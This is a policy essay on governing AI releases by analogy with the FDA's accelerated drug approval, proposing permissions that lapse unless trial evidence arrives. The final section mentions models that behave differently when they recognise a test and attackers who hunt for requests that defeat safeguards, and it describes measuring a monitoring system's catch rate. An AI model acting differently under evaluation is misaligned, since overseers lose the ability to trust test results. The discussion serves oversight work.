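Federal commitments are voluntary. Under an accord signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

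| | Status on 5 December 2026 | Independent account | Does wider release depend on a trial result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Not required | Only if the developer's own framework makes it |
| New York RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Not required | Only if the developer's own framework makes it |
| Illinois SB 315 | In effect from the start of 2027 | Annual audit from 2028 | Only if the developer's own framework makes it |
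| White House accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines pending | Outside auditor by 31 December | No such condition announced |

Audits would supply part of what was missing in September. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have confirmed which tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed and whether the company set the passing standard before or after seeing the scores. But a company can pass an audit of its procedures by following a weak rule perfectly, so such an audit checks safety only when the rule specifies a required result.

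The European Union has the strongest power to act. In August 2026 it gained powers to inspect models due for release, restrict their access to its market and fine their providers, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California congressman. Lieu is backing a bill that would require American companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. A regulator that cannot stop a model can do little about a bad trial result. But these powers alone do not keep a model restricted until a trial succeeds.

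### Accelerated approval of medicines

Medicine has had that kind of rule for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while they waited for long trials to finish. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must normally then run a confirmatory study to check whether patients live longer or feel better.

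The studies have often been late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, including 35 with at least one trial past its original completion date. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

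Many studies that finished had disappointing results. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer drug approvals for more than five years each. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 (43 per cent). Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without such evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

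These figures do not prove that accelerated approval was a mistake. Patients got the 20 successful treatments years earlier, and for someone with an untreatable cancer, earlier access can be worth the risk of taking a useless drug. A drug that has not been shown to extend life may also have other benefits. The system's slow response to bad results is a clearer failure.

Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. In 2019, a confirmatory trial found that it did not work. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, the manufacturer contested it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. All four links were formally in place, but sales could continue by default during the dispute, so the manufacturer benefited from prolonging it.

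Congress addressed some of these problems in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The FDA must set the conditions for the study, such as a target completion date, by the time it approves the drug. Companies report on progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. These changes are sensible, particularly the first, because patients have less reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo once they can get the drug without joining. It is too soon to know how much the changes have reduced the delays. The reform did not change the default that an approval lasts until somebody ends it.

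European law reverses the default by making a conditional marketing authorisation lapse after one year unless regulators renew it. They have nearly always renewed it. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency reviewed the scheme's first ten years, during which 30 medicines had received conditional authorisation. Of these, 11 had moved to standard authorisation, 17 were still conditional, companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and regulators had revoked none. Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, was first authorised in 2014 and kept its authorisation until March 2025, when the European Commission refused to renew it because further studies had failed to confirm a benefit.

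An expiry date is not enough, because regulators will usually extend permission if renewal is routine or if patients already depend on the product.

### Permissions that expire unless evidence arrives

Capability tests for AI are surrogate endpoints, like those used in accelerated approval. The governance framework describes OpenAI's automated evaluations as measuring "proxies" for risk, much as tumour shrinkage is a proxy for survival. A regulator could therefore let a developer or an agency begin limited use based on such tests, and require a trial of real outcomes before wider use.

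An expiry date changes what a supplier gains by delaying a trial result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supplier of the benefits system earns £4 million a year from the agency and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the confirmatory trial will go badly. If permission continues until someone withdraws it, a year's delay gains the supplier an expected £1.6 million (0.4 × £4 million), because it keeps sales it might have lost. If permission lapses without a result, the same delay costs it an expected £2.4 million (0.6 × £4 million), because it loses sales that a good result would have secured.

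The expiry date has to leave enough time to produce the evidence. If the agency needs three months to collect claims, nine for appeals and three for analysis, a 12-month permission will expire before the trial can finish. Everyone will then expect an extension, and the expiry date will have as little effect as it has had for most European medicines. A 15-month permission with one possible extension, for a reason the regulator publishes, would be more credible.

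A lapse should also do as little damage as possible, or officials will be reluctant to enforce it. If the evidence is late, the agency could return to having a caseworker approve every draft instead of switching the system off. Claimants would wait longer for a decision but keep the protection of human review, and the supplier would still lose the benefit of wider use. This makes a lapse easier to enforce than the withdrawal of a drug, which may leave a patient with no treatment.

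The analogy with medicines is weakest on speed, because an AI model usually changes during a four-year trial, while the chemical in a pill does not. An expiring permission, like a staged trial, therefore needs a rule for applying evidence from one version to the next. Otherwise, people will dispute after each update whether the deadline still applies.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

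In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and also help produce it. They propose that governments encourage testing before release, require more openness from companies, track harms after release, and protect independent researchers who look for flaws.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Harms that are new, hard to measure or still in the future will always have less evidence. The paper points out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies are in an even better position to use this tactic, since they control access to their models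 and much of the data about how people use them.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues regard evidence as irreplaceable and list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study AI risks. Bommasani and colleagues do not recommend waiting for proof before acting. Both would support rules that require developers to document their tests and let outsiders examine them, because such rules are useful whether the risks turn out large or small.

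They leave open what should happen in the meantime. A strict rule based on weak evidence can block useful products or set a threshold that soon becomes irrelevant. The benefits agency's claimants would wait longer if a ministry banned AI drafts on a hunch. But if a developer may continue until someone proves harm, and the developer holds the data, others may never be able to prove it. The history of accelerated approval supports Casper and colleagues on this point, because companies with a product already on sale had little reason to gather further evidence quickly.

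A permission that expires unless the company supplies evidence, and widens as it does, is a reasonable compromise when a trial can measure the harms and an agency can reverse them. Use can begin before the evidence is complete, and the company, which is best able to supply the evidence, loses its permission if it fails to do so. But trials are expensive, so large companies can meet the condition more easily than small ones. A government could reduce this problem by paying for evaluations from a common fund.

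### Harms that a trial will not find

The compromise works much less well for catastrophes. A trial measures how often something goes wrong, so it suits frequent harms such as wrongful refusals. Suppose a widely used model handles a billion requests a day, and one in a billion leads to a disaster. The model would cause about one disaster a day, but a trial of a million requests would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. Ruling out such a rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion requests without a disaster, and nobody would accept a trial that might cause one.

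Even a trial of that size would be misleading if the danger came from a deliberate attacker, because ordinary users do not search for requests that defeat a model's safeguards. A criminal might try thousands of variations and share the one that works. Many copies of the same model could also fail in the same way at once, so a long run of safe cases is less reassuring than the same number of independent ones. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

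For these risks, safety policy has to rely on evidence of what a model could do and how well the safeguards resist attack. A bad test result is a much stronger reason to impose a restriction than a good one is to lift it. If testers get a model to break into a well-protected system, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, better tools or more persistent testers might still succeed. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

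Trials can still measure how well the safeguards work. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show the alert is false within another 30 minutes. A company could stage harmless break-ins every month, without warning the staff on duty, and have an outside auditor record how many they catch and how long they take. If staff caught 190 of 200, the company would know that they miss about 5 per cent of attacks of that kind, give or take about three percentage points. A regulator could then require a minimum catch rate before a more capable model reached more users, although a real attack might look nothing like the staged ones.
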